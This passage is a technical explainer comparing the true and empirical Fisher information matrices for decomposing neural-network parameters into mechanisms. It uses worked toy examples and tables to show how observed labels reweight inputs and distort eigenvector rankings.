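# Empirical and true Fisher information as a basis for decomposing a network's parameters

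## Background: weight directions, mechanisms and the two Fisher matrices

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Its Fisher information matrix is a square table with one row and one column for each weight. It measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the weights change slightly. The matrix comes from statistics, and machine-learning researchers have long used it to speed up training and to keep a network from forgetting old tasks while it learns new ones. More recently, interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have used it to split networks into parts.

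The Fisher information matrix has two common versions. The true Fisher averages over the model's predicted distribution of labels, while the empirical Fisher uses the label recorded in the dataset for each input. Their formulas look similar, and people often substitute one for the other. Whether this matters for interpretability depends on what the parts of the decomposition are supposed to be.

### Mechanisms as directions in weight space

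Most interpretability work studies activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. The usual methods fit a simpler function to imitate what a layer does. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this function has a different form from the original layer, so it is hard to relate its parts to the weights that do the computing, or to know which weights to edit to change a behavior.

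The alternative is to look at the weights directly. A network with a million weights is a point in a million-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a way of changing all the weights together in fixed proportions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that because training produces what a network learns by moving this point, it is natural to look for the learned parts in the same space. A direction can also involve many neurons, layers and attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a text), which is useful because what a network has learned often does not match any one of these units.

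A *mechanism* here is a part of the network's parameters, usually a direction in weight space, that matters for some inputs and not for others. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that one vector in weight space implements this storage, even if it is spread over many neurons and layers. Moving the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, but removing the vector from the weights should have no effect on any other input.

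This can happen in simple ways. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a weight matrix that responds only to certain patterns of activation. If the current input produces a pattern at right angles to those, the matrix multiplies it to zero and nothing downstream changes. Similarly, a ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, and small changes to the weights feeding it then do nothing. Whether a large network really consists of separable mechanisms is a separate question, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one has to accept the idea philosophically first.

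Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, use the working assumption that, for a given input, many components of the parameters take no part in the computation, so changing the weights along them does not change the output. Conversely, one can test a direction by changing the weights slightly along it. If the output for an input stays the same, that output does not locally depend on the direction.

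*Parameter decomposition* means splitting a trained network's weights, or its sensitivity to weight changes, into *components* meant to match its mechanisms. Braun and colleagues split the weights by training a set of vectors to add up to them, while using as few vectors as possible for each input and keeping each vector as simple as possible. Methods based on the Fisher matrix start from the sensitivities instead. Both approaches can return components that don't match a mechanism, so each component still has to be checked.

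### A network with two weights

Suppose a small network labels each input "yes" or "no" and has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Given an input (x₁, x₂), it computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and assigns "yes" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Larger networks compute a score for each class or token, and these scores are called *logits*. Let both weights be 0.69. Input A, (1, 1), has a score of 1.38 and a probability of about 0.8 for "yes". Input B, (1, −1), has a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. The model's *predictive distribution* for an input is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible labels.

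Raising w₁ a little and lowering w₂ by the same amount is a step in the direction (1, −1). This step changes the score of B but not the score of A. A step in the direction (1, 1) changes only the score of A, so each direction is a simple example of a mechanism.

A *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of a probability. A *gradient* lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. For input A, the gradient of the log-probability is (0.2, 0.2) for "yes" and (−0.8, −0.8) for "no", so raising either weight makes "yes" more likely. The *outer product* of a vector with itself is the table of products of all pairs of its entries. For (0.2, 0.2) this is a two-by-two table with 0.04 in every cell, and for (−0.8, −0.8) it is a two-by-two table with 0.64 in every cell.

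An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its *eigenvalue* is the factor by which it does so. The table filled with 0.04 multiplies (1, 1) by 0.08 and (1, −1) by zero, so its eigenvectors separate the direction that matters for A from the one that does not. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over labels drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the label's probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. It is zero only when the distributions agree.

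### The per-input Fisher

Write θ for all the weights together, p_θ(y|x) for the probability that the model gives label y on input x, and g(x, y) for the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. The *per-input Fisher* is the outer product of this gradient with itself, averaged over labels drawn from the model's own predictive distribution:

F(x) = Σ_y p_θ(y|x) g(x, y) g(x, y)ᵀ

For input A, every cell of the matrix is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. What makes the matrix useful is its link to the KL divergence. If δ is a small change to the weights, then

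KL(p_θ, p_θ+δ) ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ

where both distributions are the model's predictions for x, before and after the change. To see why, expand the logarithm of the new probabilities in powers of δ. The first-order term is the average gradient, and under the model's own predictions this average is exactly zero, because probabilities must always add up to one. (For A, 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.) The second-order term contains the average curvature of the log-probability, which, again under the model's own predictions, equals minus the average outer product of gradients. Both steps need the average to run over the model's predictions. Put other labels in and neither holds in general.

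The approximation is good for small steps. Adding 0.1 to both weights raises the probability of "yes" on A from 0.80 to 0.83. The exact divergence is 0.0031, and the formula gives 0.0032. Adding 0.1 to one weight and subtracting it from the other makes both values zero. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) shows that the error is third-order in the step size, and that swapping the two distributions inside the divergence leaves the second-order term the same.

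So δᵀF(x)δ quantifies the weight-space test. It is large for directions that the prediction on x depends on, and zero for directions that have no local effect on it. Matena and Raffel (2023) build their method on this in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*. They reason that a change to the weights affects the prediction for an input if and only if it disturbs some part of the model used to process that input, so the input's Fisher matrix contains information about which parts are used.

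The word "locally" matters here. Suppose an output depends on the product of two weights that are both zero. Changing either one alone does nothing and the gradient is zero, so the Fisher is zero, yet changing both together alters the output. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn about such cases, where a loss is flat to second order but rises with the fourth power of the step. Removing a direction from the weights, as in the blue sky example, can also be too large a change for a second-order formula to cover.

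Their paper is also relevant to the choice of labels. To count how many directions a network's behavior depends on, they measure how far the changed network's outputs are from those of the original network. They don't use the training loss because two different functions can have the same average loss. They measure the distance with squared error and suggest the KL divergence for language models. With the KL divergence, the curvature at the original weights is the average of the per-input Fishers, which involves no recorded labels.

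### The true Fisher and the empirical Fisher

A dataset contains N inputs x₁ to x_N, each with an *observed label* yₙ, which for a language model is the next token of the text. The *true Fisher* is the average of the per-input Fishers, and the *empirical Fisher* is the same average with the observed label in place of the predictive distribution:

True Fisher: F = (1/N) Σₙ Σ_y p_θ(y|xₙ) g(xₙ, y) g(xₙ, y)ᵀ

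Empirical Fisher: F̃ = (1/N) Σₙ Σ_y 1(y = yₙ) g(xₙ, y) g(xₙ, y)ᵀ

The true and empirical Fisher matrices differ only in the weight on each outer product of gradients. The true Fisher uses the model's probability p_θ(y|xₙ) as the weight. Replacing it with 1(y = yₙ), which is one for the observed label and zero for every other, gives the empirical Fisher and reduces the inner sum to a single term. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) and *Complete-SVD* (2026) both define the empirical Fisher by this substitution. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) describes two nested averages, an outer one over inputs and an inner one over labels, and the two matrices differ only in the inner one.

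For input A, the true Fisher's contribution has 0.16 in every cell, regardless of the observed label. The empirical Fisher's contribution has 0.04 in every cell if the observed label is "yes" and 0.64 if it is "no". A third option is the *predicted-class gradient*, which is computed for the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. It gives 0.04 here whichever label is observed, and it produces neither the true Fisher nor the empirical one.

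People use observed labels mostly to save computation. Training already computes gradients for those labels, so the empirical Fisher requires almost no extra computation, as Martens notes. *Complete-SVD* adds that the correct label matters most for the loss. That is a fair reason if the goal is to preserve the loss, but it is less obviously relevant if the goal is to find which weights a prediction depends on.

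### What "empirical" means

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, found that statisticians and machine learning researchers use the name "empirical Fisher" for different matrices. In statistics, the plain Fisher averages over every input that could occur. Nobody can compute that average for a neural network, so statisticians average over a sample of inputs and call the result "empirical", although its labels still come from the model. In machine learning, that same matrix is simply "the Fisher", and "empirical" means that the labels come from the data as well. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) uses another set of names, in which FIM stands for Fisher information matrix.

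| Inputs | Labels | Usual name in statistics | Usual name in machine learning | Name in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible inputs | From the model | Fisher | – | True FIM |
| From the dataset | From the model | Empirical Fisher | Fisher | Expected empirical FIM |
| From the dataset | From the dataset | – | Empirical Fisher | Observed empirical FIM |

The true Fisher as defined above is the middle row. Kunstner and colleagues grant that the statisticians' usage is more accurate, but follow the machine-learning convention because more of their readers know it. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search through Variance of Knowledge of Deep Network Weights* (2025) instead uses "empirical" in the statistical sense and calls using true labels in that formula a common misconception. Readers who see "empirical Fisher" in a paper therefore have to check the formula,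 and preferably the code. Kunstner and colleagues list algorithms whose inventors used the true Fisher but which other programmers later rebuilt with the empirical one.

A Monte Carlo estimate of the true Fisher draws labels at random from the model's predictions and gets more accurate as the sample grows. On input A, it would draw "yes" four times in five and "no" once in five, and the average would settle at 0.16. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, call the gradients for these sampled labels "would-be" gradients because the labels are hypothetical. The empirical Fisher uses the labels observed in the data, so it is not a Monte Carlo estimate of the true Fisher, although its name also suggests that it is. If every copy of input A in the data is labelled "yes", the empirical value stays at 0.04 however many copies there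 are. The two matrices approach each other only to the extent that the model's probabilities match the actual label frequencies.

### Two ways to get components

Suppose one has settled on a matrix. There are two routes from it to a set of components.

The first approach is to average the Fisher over the data and take its eigenvectors. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) do this for the weight matrices of language and vision models in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. The full Fisher is too large to store, so they use K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which approximates a layer's Fisher by combining a covariance of the layer's inputs with a covariance of its output gradients. Each eigenvector is a direction in the layer's weights, and its eigenvalue measures how sensitive the predictions are to that direction on average over the data.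 Ranking directions by eigenvalue therefore favors those that many inputs share. Merullo and colleagues find that a direction to which a single memorized example is very sensitive can have low curvature on average, because other examples do not depend on it.

The second route keeps one matrix per input and factors the whole collection. Matena and Raffel look for a set of vectors hⱼ and non-negative coefficients Wᵢⱼ such that, for every input xᵢ,

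F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

Each hⱼ is a component, and Wᵢⱼ measures how strongly input i depends on it. The averaged matrix doesn't contain this information, because summing over inputs combines their separate contributions.

The routes also differ in geometry, because a Fisher matrix's eigenvectors are orthogonal and cannot outnumber the weights. If we add a third input C, which is (1, 0), to the small network, only w₁ matters for it. The three inputs now depend on three different directions, but the average matrix still has only two eigenvectors, and neither lines up with any of the three. Factoring doesn't have these limits, so three components can reproduce the three matrices exactly. Chrisman and colleagues expect real networks to have such overlapping mechanisms, since a network limited to orthogonal directions could hold far fewer of them. Their method also works input by input, but it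 needs neither Fisher matrix because it factors gradients of the difference between the outputs for two inputs.

The choice of label affects both routes. When the average is over A and B alone, the true Fisher ranks the direction (1, −1) first, with an eigenvalue of 0.25, and (1, 1) second, with 0.16. If the observed label for input A is "no", the eigenvalue for (1, 1) under the empirical Fisher is 0.64, and that direction ranks first. One recorded label, to which the network assigned low probability, has reversed the order of the network's two mechanisms, although the network and inputs are the same. When inputs have more than two possible labels, the per-input matrices can differ in more than size, because the empirical Fisher uses the gradient for a single label, while the true Fisher can use many gradients from the full predictive distribution.

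It is still unclear which choice of labels, if either, yields components that match mechanisms. The KL relation is a good argument that the true Fisher measures what a prediction depends on, but a correct measure of sensitivity may not decompose into the parts that a network actually uses, and a cruder measure might.

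## How the label choice sets each input's weight in the average

Averaging over a dataset multiplies every input's matrix by the same factor, 1/N, but some inputs contribute far more than others because their matrices are larger. Labels affect a matrix's size through the gradient, which can be split into two steps, one from the weights to the logits and one from the logits to the log-probability. The labels enter only in the second step.

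### The two matrices in terms of the logits

For one input, a network with C possible labels computes a list of C logits, z. The *softmax* function converts these into a list of probabilities, p, where p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). The *Jacobian* of the logits, J, is a table with one row per logit and one column per network weight, in which each row is the gradient of that logit. The *one-hot vector* for label y, e_y, has a one in position y and zeros elsewhere.

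The log-probability of label y is z_y − log Σ_k exp(z_k). Its derivative with respect to the logits is e_y − p, so by the chain rule its gradient with respect to the weights is

g(x, y) = Jᵀ(e_y − p)

The outer product of this vector with itself, for the observed label, is the input's contribution to the empirical Fisher. The true Fisher needs the average over labels drawn from p. Multiplying out (e_y − p)(e_y − p)ᵀ gives four terms. The term e_y e_yᵀ averages to diag(p), the table with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each of the two cross terms averages to −ppᵀ, and the last term is ppᵀ. The two contributions are therefore

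True Fisher: Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Empirical Fisher: Jᵀ(e_y − p)(e_y − p)ᵀJ

Dangel and colleagues write a family of curvature matrices in this form, with a small output-space matrix between two copies of the Jacobian J. J depends only on the network and the input, so the label choice affects the curvature matrix only through the middle matrix.

The middle table of the true Fisher is also the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is minus the log-probability of the observed label, and that label appears in it only through the term −z_y. A linear term changes a function's slope but not its curvature, so the second derivative is diag(p) − ppᵀ whatever the label. Martens shows that the true Fisher therefore equals the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix for a broad class of output distributions, including the softmax. This matrix is the curvature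 the loss would have if the logits were linear functions of the weights. The empirical Fisher instead squares the slope, which depends on the label.

There is good evidence that the label-free formula describes real language models. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) used the same sandwich, but took derivatives over a layer's activations instead of the weights. Picozzi changed the activations slightly in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, covering 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and compared the measured KL divergence of the output with the formula's advance prediction. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. This supports the formula as a measure of local sensitivity, but it doesn't test whether directions in weight space correspond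 to mechanisms.

### One label gives one direction

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions it does not send to zero. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so diag(p) − ppᵀ sends that one direction to zero and has rank C − 1. The per-input Fisher therefore has rank at most C − 1. Each input's contribution to the empirical Fisher is the outer product of one vector with itself, so its rank is at most 1.

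Martens gives the corresponding rank bounds for the averages. With N inputs and C classes, the empirical Fisher has rank at most N, and the true Fisher has rank at most N(C − 1). For 1,000 inputs and ten classes, these limits are 1,000 and 9,000. Each eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is a possible component, so the limits also cap the number of components from the averaged matrix.

In a language model, C is the size of the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and most tokens have almost no probability in a given context. Picozzi's measurements suggest that the extra rank still adds many directions of appreciable size. In models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues of the output Fisher decline slowly from the second to the eightieth, roughly in inverse proportion to their position in the ranking.

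A made-up example shows what a single label can leave out. Given "She ordered a glass of iced", a language model assigns probabilities of 0.4 to "tea", 0.4 to "coffee" and 0.2 to "water". Suppose the gradients of the three logits are orthogonal unit vectors. One mechanism moves probability between tea and coffee, and another moves it between water and the other two drinks. The table gives δᵀMδ for a unit step δ along each mechanism, where M is the input's matrix.

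| Matrix for this input | Tea against coffee | Water against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Empirical Fisher, text continues "tea" | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Empirical Fisher, text continues "coffee" | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Empirical Fisher, text continues "water" | 0 | 0.96 |

The prediction is most sensitive to the mechanism that separates "tea" from "coffee". If the text continues with "water", the empirical Fisher assigns that mechanism exactly zero, because a small shift of probability from "coffee" to "tea" leaves the probability of "water" unchanged to first order.

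### When the labels vary

A large dataset may contain many inputs that are nearly the same, with different continuations. Suppose that they share J and p and that their observed labels follow some distribution q. The middle table of the empirical Fisher then has the average

diag(q) − qqᵀ + (q − p)(q − p)ᵀ

The part diag(q) − qqᵀ measures how much the labels vary. The remaining part is the outer product of the model's error, q − p, with itself. If the model's probabilities are correct, then q equals p, the error part is zero, and the average is diag(p) − ppᵀ, the same as for the true Fisher. In the drinks example, weighting the last three rows of the table by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 gives 0.40 and 0.24 again.

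At the other extreme, the label is always the same, so diag(q) − qqᵀ is zero and only the error part remains. If every copy of the sentence continues with "water", the average over all copies still contains only one direction. A model can fit its data very well without p being equal to q. For example, if it assigns probability 0.9 to a label that always occurs, its top prediction is always right, but its empirical and true contributions differ by a factor of nine.

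### With two classes, only the size differs

For two classes, C − 1 equals 1, so both matrices have rank one and contain the same direction. Let j be the gradient of the difference between the two logits, and p_y the probability that the model gives the observed label. The gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p_y)j for the observed label and −p_y j for the other one. Averaging their outer products with probabilities p_y and 1 − p_y gives

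p_y(1 − p_y)² + (1 − p_y)p_y² = p_y(1 − p_y)

as the factor in front of jjᵀ in the true Fisher. The empirical Fisher has (1 − p_y)² in the same place. Their ratio, empirical to true, is (1 − p_y)/p_y.

For input A of the two-weight network, these formulas give the familiar 0.16 for the true Fisher, and 0.04 or 0.64 for the empirical one. The range becomes much wider when the model is more confident:

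| Probability of the observed label, p_y | True weight, p_y(1 − p_y) | Empirical weight, (1 − p_y)² | Empirical divided by true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | about 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 99 |

The true weight is the same in the top and bottom rows because it depends on the model's confidence, not on whether the model is right. The empirical weight differs between those rows by a factor of almost 10,000. The two weights are equal at p_y = 0.5, whichever label the dataset contains.

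The ratio of an input's weight in the empirical Fisher to its weight in the true Fisher is e^L − 1, where L = −log p_y is the training loss on that input. The empirical Fisher therefore gives an input more weight than the true Fisher when the loss is above log 2, about 0.69, and the ratio grows exponentially with the loss.

With more than two classes there is no single factor to compare, but the sum of the middle table's diagonal entries is a reasonable substitute. This sum is 1 − Σp_c² for the true Fisher and 1 − 2p_y + Σp_c² for the empirical one. By this measure, the empirical Fisher gives an input more weight than the true Fisher exactly when p_y is below Σp_c², the average probability that the model gives to a label drawn from its own predictions. In the drinks example, Σp_c² is 0.36, so the true Fisher's sum is 0.64. The empirical sum is 0.96 if the label is "water", which has probability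 0.2, and 0.56 if it is "tea", which has probability 0.4.

A small share of inputs can therefore supply nearly all of an empirical Fisher. If a two-class model gives the observed label 0.99 on 98% of inputs and 0.01 on the other 2%, and all the logit gradients have the same length, the 2% contribute 99.5% of the total. *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model* (Hua, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) uses the diagonal of the empirical Fisher to compress fine-tuned BERT language models. The method averages each parameter's squared loss gradient over the training examples and most accurately preserves the parameters with the largest averages. If a fine-tuned model gets a few examples badly wrong, those examples could largely determine which parameters count as important.

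Multiplying an entire Fisher matrix by a constant would not affect the decomposition, since it changes neither the eigenvectors nor their order. The label choice instead multiplies each input's contribution by a factor that varies between inputs. An experiment by van de Ven involves both kinds of change. It used elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects old skills during new training by penalizing changes to each weight in proportion to its diagonal Fisher entry. Each benchmark split an image dataset into five tasks of two classes each, with a separate output layer per task, so the exact and empirical Fisher differed only in how much weight they gave each input.

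On the easier benchmark, Split MNIST, the exact true Fisher and the empirical Fisher both reached 99.12% accuracy once van de Ven had tuned the strength of the penalty, although the different ways of computing the Fisher worked well over very different ranges of that strength. Tuning can compensate for a difference in overall size. On the harder Split CIFAR-10, the exact true Fisher reached 84.91% and the empirical one 83.28%, compared with 69.53% for no penalty. Van de Ven considers the exact version substantially better, but the standard errors over 30 runs are 0.65 and 0.77, so if the runs are independent, the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Unequal weights probably reduced accuracy somewhat here, but far less than one might expect from a factor of 10,000.

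### Squared error: the residual replaces a constant

A network that predicts numbers has no softmax, but the same derivation works if we treat its output f as the mean of a bell curve with a variance of one. Minimizing squared error is then equivalent to maximizing the log-probability under that curve. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to f is y − f, the error on that input. If y is drawn from the model's own bell curve, the average of (y − f)² is the variance, which is one. Each input therefore contributes JᵀJ to the true Fisher, regardless of its label or how good the prediction is.

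For a single output, Kunstner and colleagues derive r²JᵀJ as each input's term in the empirical Fisher, where r = f − y is the *residual*. An input with a residual of 10 therefore gets 10,000 times the weight of one with a residual of 0.1. Because r² has no upper bound, a single bad measurement can dominate the average. In two-class classification, the corresponding factor cannot exceed one.

If the network fits every training example exactly, the empirical Fisher is zero, leaving nothing to decompose. Martens gives an example in which the network's output is its single weight θ and the only target is zero. The true Fisher is 1 for every θ. The empirical Fisher is θ², which is zero at the solution θ = 0, even though the output depends on the weight as strongly there as anywhere else.

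When the network has several outputs, the label choice also affects which directions each input contributes. The true Fisher's contribution is still JᵀJ, which can span as many directions as there are outputs. The empirical Fisher's contribution is JᵀrrᵀJ, where r is now the vector of residuals. It has at most one direction, Jᵀr, which is the sum of the outputs' gradients weighted by their residuals.

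### Three mechanisms in one average

The following example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows how these weights affect a decomposition. A two-class network has three mechanisms, and each input uses exactly one of them. The gradients of the logit difference, one for each mechanism, are orthogonal unit vectors, so they are eigenvectors of the averaged matrix. Each mechanism's eigenvalue is the share of inputs that use it, multiplied by their weight.

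- Mechanism A handles 10% of inputs, on which the model is uncertain (p_y = 0.5).
- Mechanism B handles 80% of inputs, on which the model is confident and right (p_y = 0.99).
- Mechanism C handles 10% of inputs, on which the model is confident but the recorded label contradicts it (p_y = 0.01).

The last column of the table uses the predicted-class gradient, whose factor is the square of one minus the largest probability.

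| Mechanism | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Predicted-class gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, uncertain | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| B, confident and right | 0.0079 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
| C, confident and contradicted | 0.00099 | 0.098 | 0.00001 |
| Order | A, B, C | C, A, B | A, B, C |

C ranks last under the true Fisher but first under the empirical Fisher, where it accounts for about 80% of the total. Keeping only the two leading eigenvectors of the empirical Fisher would discard the mechanism behind four fifths of the network's behavior. The predicted-class gradient keeps the true Fisher's order but exaggerates the differences, raising A's share of the total from 74% to 99.6%.

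Very few contradicted labels are enough to change the empirical ranking. With the shares of A and B held fixed, C overtakes B once it handles about one input in 12,000, and overtakes A at about 2.6% of inputs. Under the true Fisher, C would need to handle as many inputs as B to match it. Shares of this size are not unusual, because text contains many surprising continuations and most labelled datasets contain some errors.

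The true Fisher does not rank mechanisms by importance. B handles eight times as many inputs as A, but its eigenvalue is less than a third of A's. When the model already assigns a probability of 0.99 to one label, a small change in the logits barely changes the probabilities, so a mechanism that makes the network very confident also lowers its own measured sensitivity. The Fisher measures only the effect of small parameter changes, and removing B altogether might still severely damage the network's predictions.

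One can also argue for the empirical order. If the aim is to find what drives the network's errors, C is the mechanism of interest, and the empirical Fisher ranks it first. The labels also contain information about the world that the predictions lack. However, the ranking then describes the network together with its dataset. Correcting the labels of the inputs that use C lowers its empirical eigenvalue from 0.098 to 0.00001, although the network is unchanged.

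### Averaging mixes mechanisms that overlap

Assuming that mechanisms are orthogonal is convenient because the eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix are orthogonal. If two mechanisms overlap, averaging their matrices loses information under either choice of labels.

Suppose two mechanisms have unit directions u and v, 60° apart, and both have weight w in the average. The matrix is then w(uuᵀ + vvᵀ). Its eigenvectors lie along u + v, with eigenvalue 1.5w, and along u − v, with eigenvalue 0.5w. The leading eigenvector is 30° from both u and v, and neither eigenvector matches a mechanism's direction. A step along u + v changes the predictions for both groups of inputs.

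Unequal weights pull the leading eigenvector toward the heavier mechanism. With a weight of 1 for u and 0.01 for v, it lies about 0.25° from u. The other eigenvector must be perpendicular to the leading one, so it lies about 30° from v. The decomposition therefore recovers u almost perfectly but v only roughly.

The weights can be this unequal even when every label is correct. Suppose that equally many inputs use each mechanism, and that the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 on inputs that use u and 0.99 on inputs that use v. The empirical weights are then 0.01 and 0.0001, a ratio of 100 to 1. The true weights are 0.09 and 0.0099, a ratio of about 9 to 1, and the leading eigenvector of the true Fisher lies nearly 3° from u.

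The difference is larger when labels contradict a confident model. Keep the two groups equal in size, but let p_y be 0.99 on the inputs that use u and 0.01 on those that use v. The true weights are both 0.0099, so the leading eigenvector is the mixture at 30° from each mechanism. The empirical weights are 0.0001 and 0.9801, so the leading eigenvector practically coincides with v. The label choice has turned it by 30°, in the same network and on the same inputs. *So the choice changes which directions a decomposition returns, as well as their order.*

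In this example, the empirical Fisher's eigenvectors come closer to a real mechanism than the true Fisher's do, because one group of labels is wrong. The wrong labels make the weights lopsided, which moves the eigenvectors toward one mechanism instead of a mixture. This effect shouldn't be relied on, but it shows that a better measure of sensitivity can produce eigenvectors that are further from the real mechanisms.

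### How much an input counts, and how much of it is visible

The label choice changes the size of an input's matrix, and therefore how much the input counts in the average. It also changes how much of the input's processing the matrix contains. In two-class problems, the label choice changes only the size, while in the drinks example it changes both.

A simple way to remove the effect on size is to first scale every per-input matrix to the same norm. Matena and Raffel do this in their factorization method, using the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They use the full predictive distribution, but still found that without this scaling, examples with large matrices, which are usually atypical, dominate the fit. Matrices can also be large because J is large, which the choice of labels doesn't affect.

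With two classes, the true Fisher, the empirical Fisher and the predicted-class gradient all give multiples of jjᵀ, so scaling makes their matrices identical and the label choice no longer matters. In the three-mechanism example, the eigenvalues become the shares of inputs, 0.8 for B and 0.1 each for A and C. B now ranks first, an order that none of the unscaled versions gave. The tie between A and C creates a new problem, because the average now scales every direction in the plane containing them by the same amount. Any two perpendicular directions in that plane are therefore valid eigenvectors, and the matrix doesn't determine which directions correspond to the mechanisms.

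In *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on how much of the damage from using the empirical Fisher comes from the sizes of the examples' contributions. They study training methods that multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher. The inverse turns small contributions into large ones, so with the empirical Fisher these methods favor examples that the model already fits well. Wu, Yu and colleagues show that each update targets the same reduction in loss on every example, however well the model has learned it. A decomposition uses the matrix without inverting it, so it favors badly fitted examples instead.

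The correction makes the intended reduction proportional to the squared length of e_y − p, the gradient at the logits. If the examples' gradients are linearly independent and there is no damping term to stabilize the inverse, this is equivalent to dividing each example's outer product by that squared length. The corrected method still uses one observed label per example. But in tests that fine-tuned T5 (a language model) and a vision transformer, its updates were consistently closer to those of the exact true Fisher than the uncorrected method's were. They were also closer than updates from a Fisher estimated with sampled labels.

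For training, then, much of the empirical Fisher's error seems to lie in the sizes of the contributions. But the correction does not reproduce the true Fisher. With two classes, the division cancels (1 − p_y)² and leaves a constant weight, whereas the true Fisher's weight is p_y(1 − p_y). Missing directions may also matter less in training, where an update needs only one direction, than in a decomposition, where the directions are the result.

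Scaling cannot restore a direction that the chosen label left out. In the drinks example, dividing each matrix by its Frobenius norm gives these values:

| Scaled matrix | Tea against coffee | Water against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Empirical Fisher, "tea" or "coffee" | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Empirical Fisher, "water" | 0 | 1 |

When the text continues with "water", the mechanism that separates tea from coffee is still absent, so a method that factors one matrix per input would have to find it from other inputs.

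Scaling also distorts the average in the one case where observed labels would have given the right one, which is when the labels follow the model's predictions. Without scaling, averaging the empirical matrices over many copies of the sentence reproduces the true Fisher's 0.40 and 0.24, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Scaling each matrix before averaging with the same probabilities gives 0.71 and 0.29, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. The "water" matrices were larger because that label is rarer, and scaling removes the extra size that compensated for the rarity.

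## Why the empirical Fisher is a poor measure of sensitivity, and when it is close enough

Most people who use the empirical Fisher treat it as an approximation to the true one that is easier to compute. Martens questioned this in 2014, and Kunstner and colleagues examined the usual defences in 2019. Both papers are about *natural gradient descent*, which trains a network by multiplying the gradient of the loss by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. Some of their objections therefore apply only to training, but others also apply to a decomposition.

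### How each matrix relates to the Hessian

The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. It describes how the loss curves around the current weights. For a network with a single output f and a loss of half the squared residual, each input contributes two terms to the Hessian:

JᵀJ + r∇²f

Here r is the residual and ∇²f contains the second derivatives of the output. The term JᵀJ is also the input's contribution to the true Fisher. If the network fits every training example exactly, r is zero and the true Fisher equals the Hessian. If the fit is imperfect, Kunstner and colleagues bound the difference between the true Fisher and the Hessian using the total size of the residuals and an upper limit on the outputs' curvature. The same argument works for a softmax classifier, with the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in place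 of r.

As the fit improves and the residual r goes to zero, the true Fisher gets closer to the Hessian, but the empirical Fisher's contribution, r²JᵀJ, vanishes.

This contrast is starker for squared error than for classifiers. In a classifier, the true Fisher's weight also goes to zero as the model becomes certain of the right label, but the empirical Fisher's weight shrinks faster.

### A split of the loss that discards the curvature

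One defence of the empirical Fisher is that it is a generalized Gauss–Newton matrix. To build such a matrix, one writes the loss as an outer function applied to an inner function, then keeps the outer function's curvature and treats the inner function as linear. In the usual split, the inner function computes the logits and the outer function computes the cross-entropy from them.

The empirical Fisher comes from a different split, in which the inner function computes p, the probability of the observed label, and the outer function is −log p. The slope of −log p is −1/p, and its second derivative is 1/p², the square of the slope. This split therefore keeps the curvature ∇p∇pᵀ/p², the outer product of the log-probability gradient with itself.

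This satisfies the formal definition, but Kunstner and colleagues point out that the definition permits splits that approximate the Hessian badly. What matters is how much curvature the split throws away. For a two-class network, one can calculate this for the curvature with respect to the difference between the logits:

| p_y | Actual curvature | Kept by the −log p split | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
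| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | −0.9702 |

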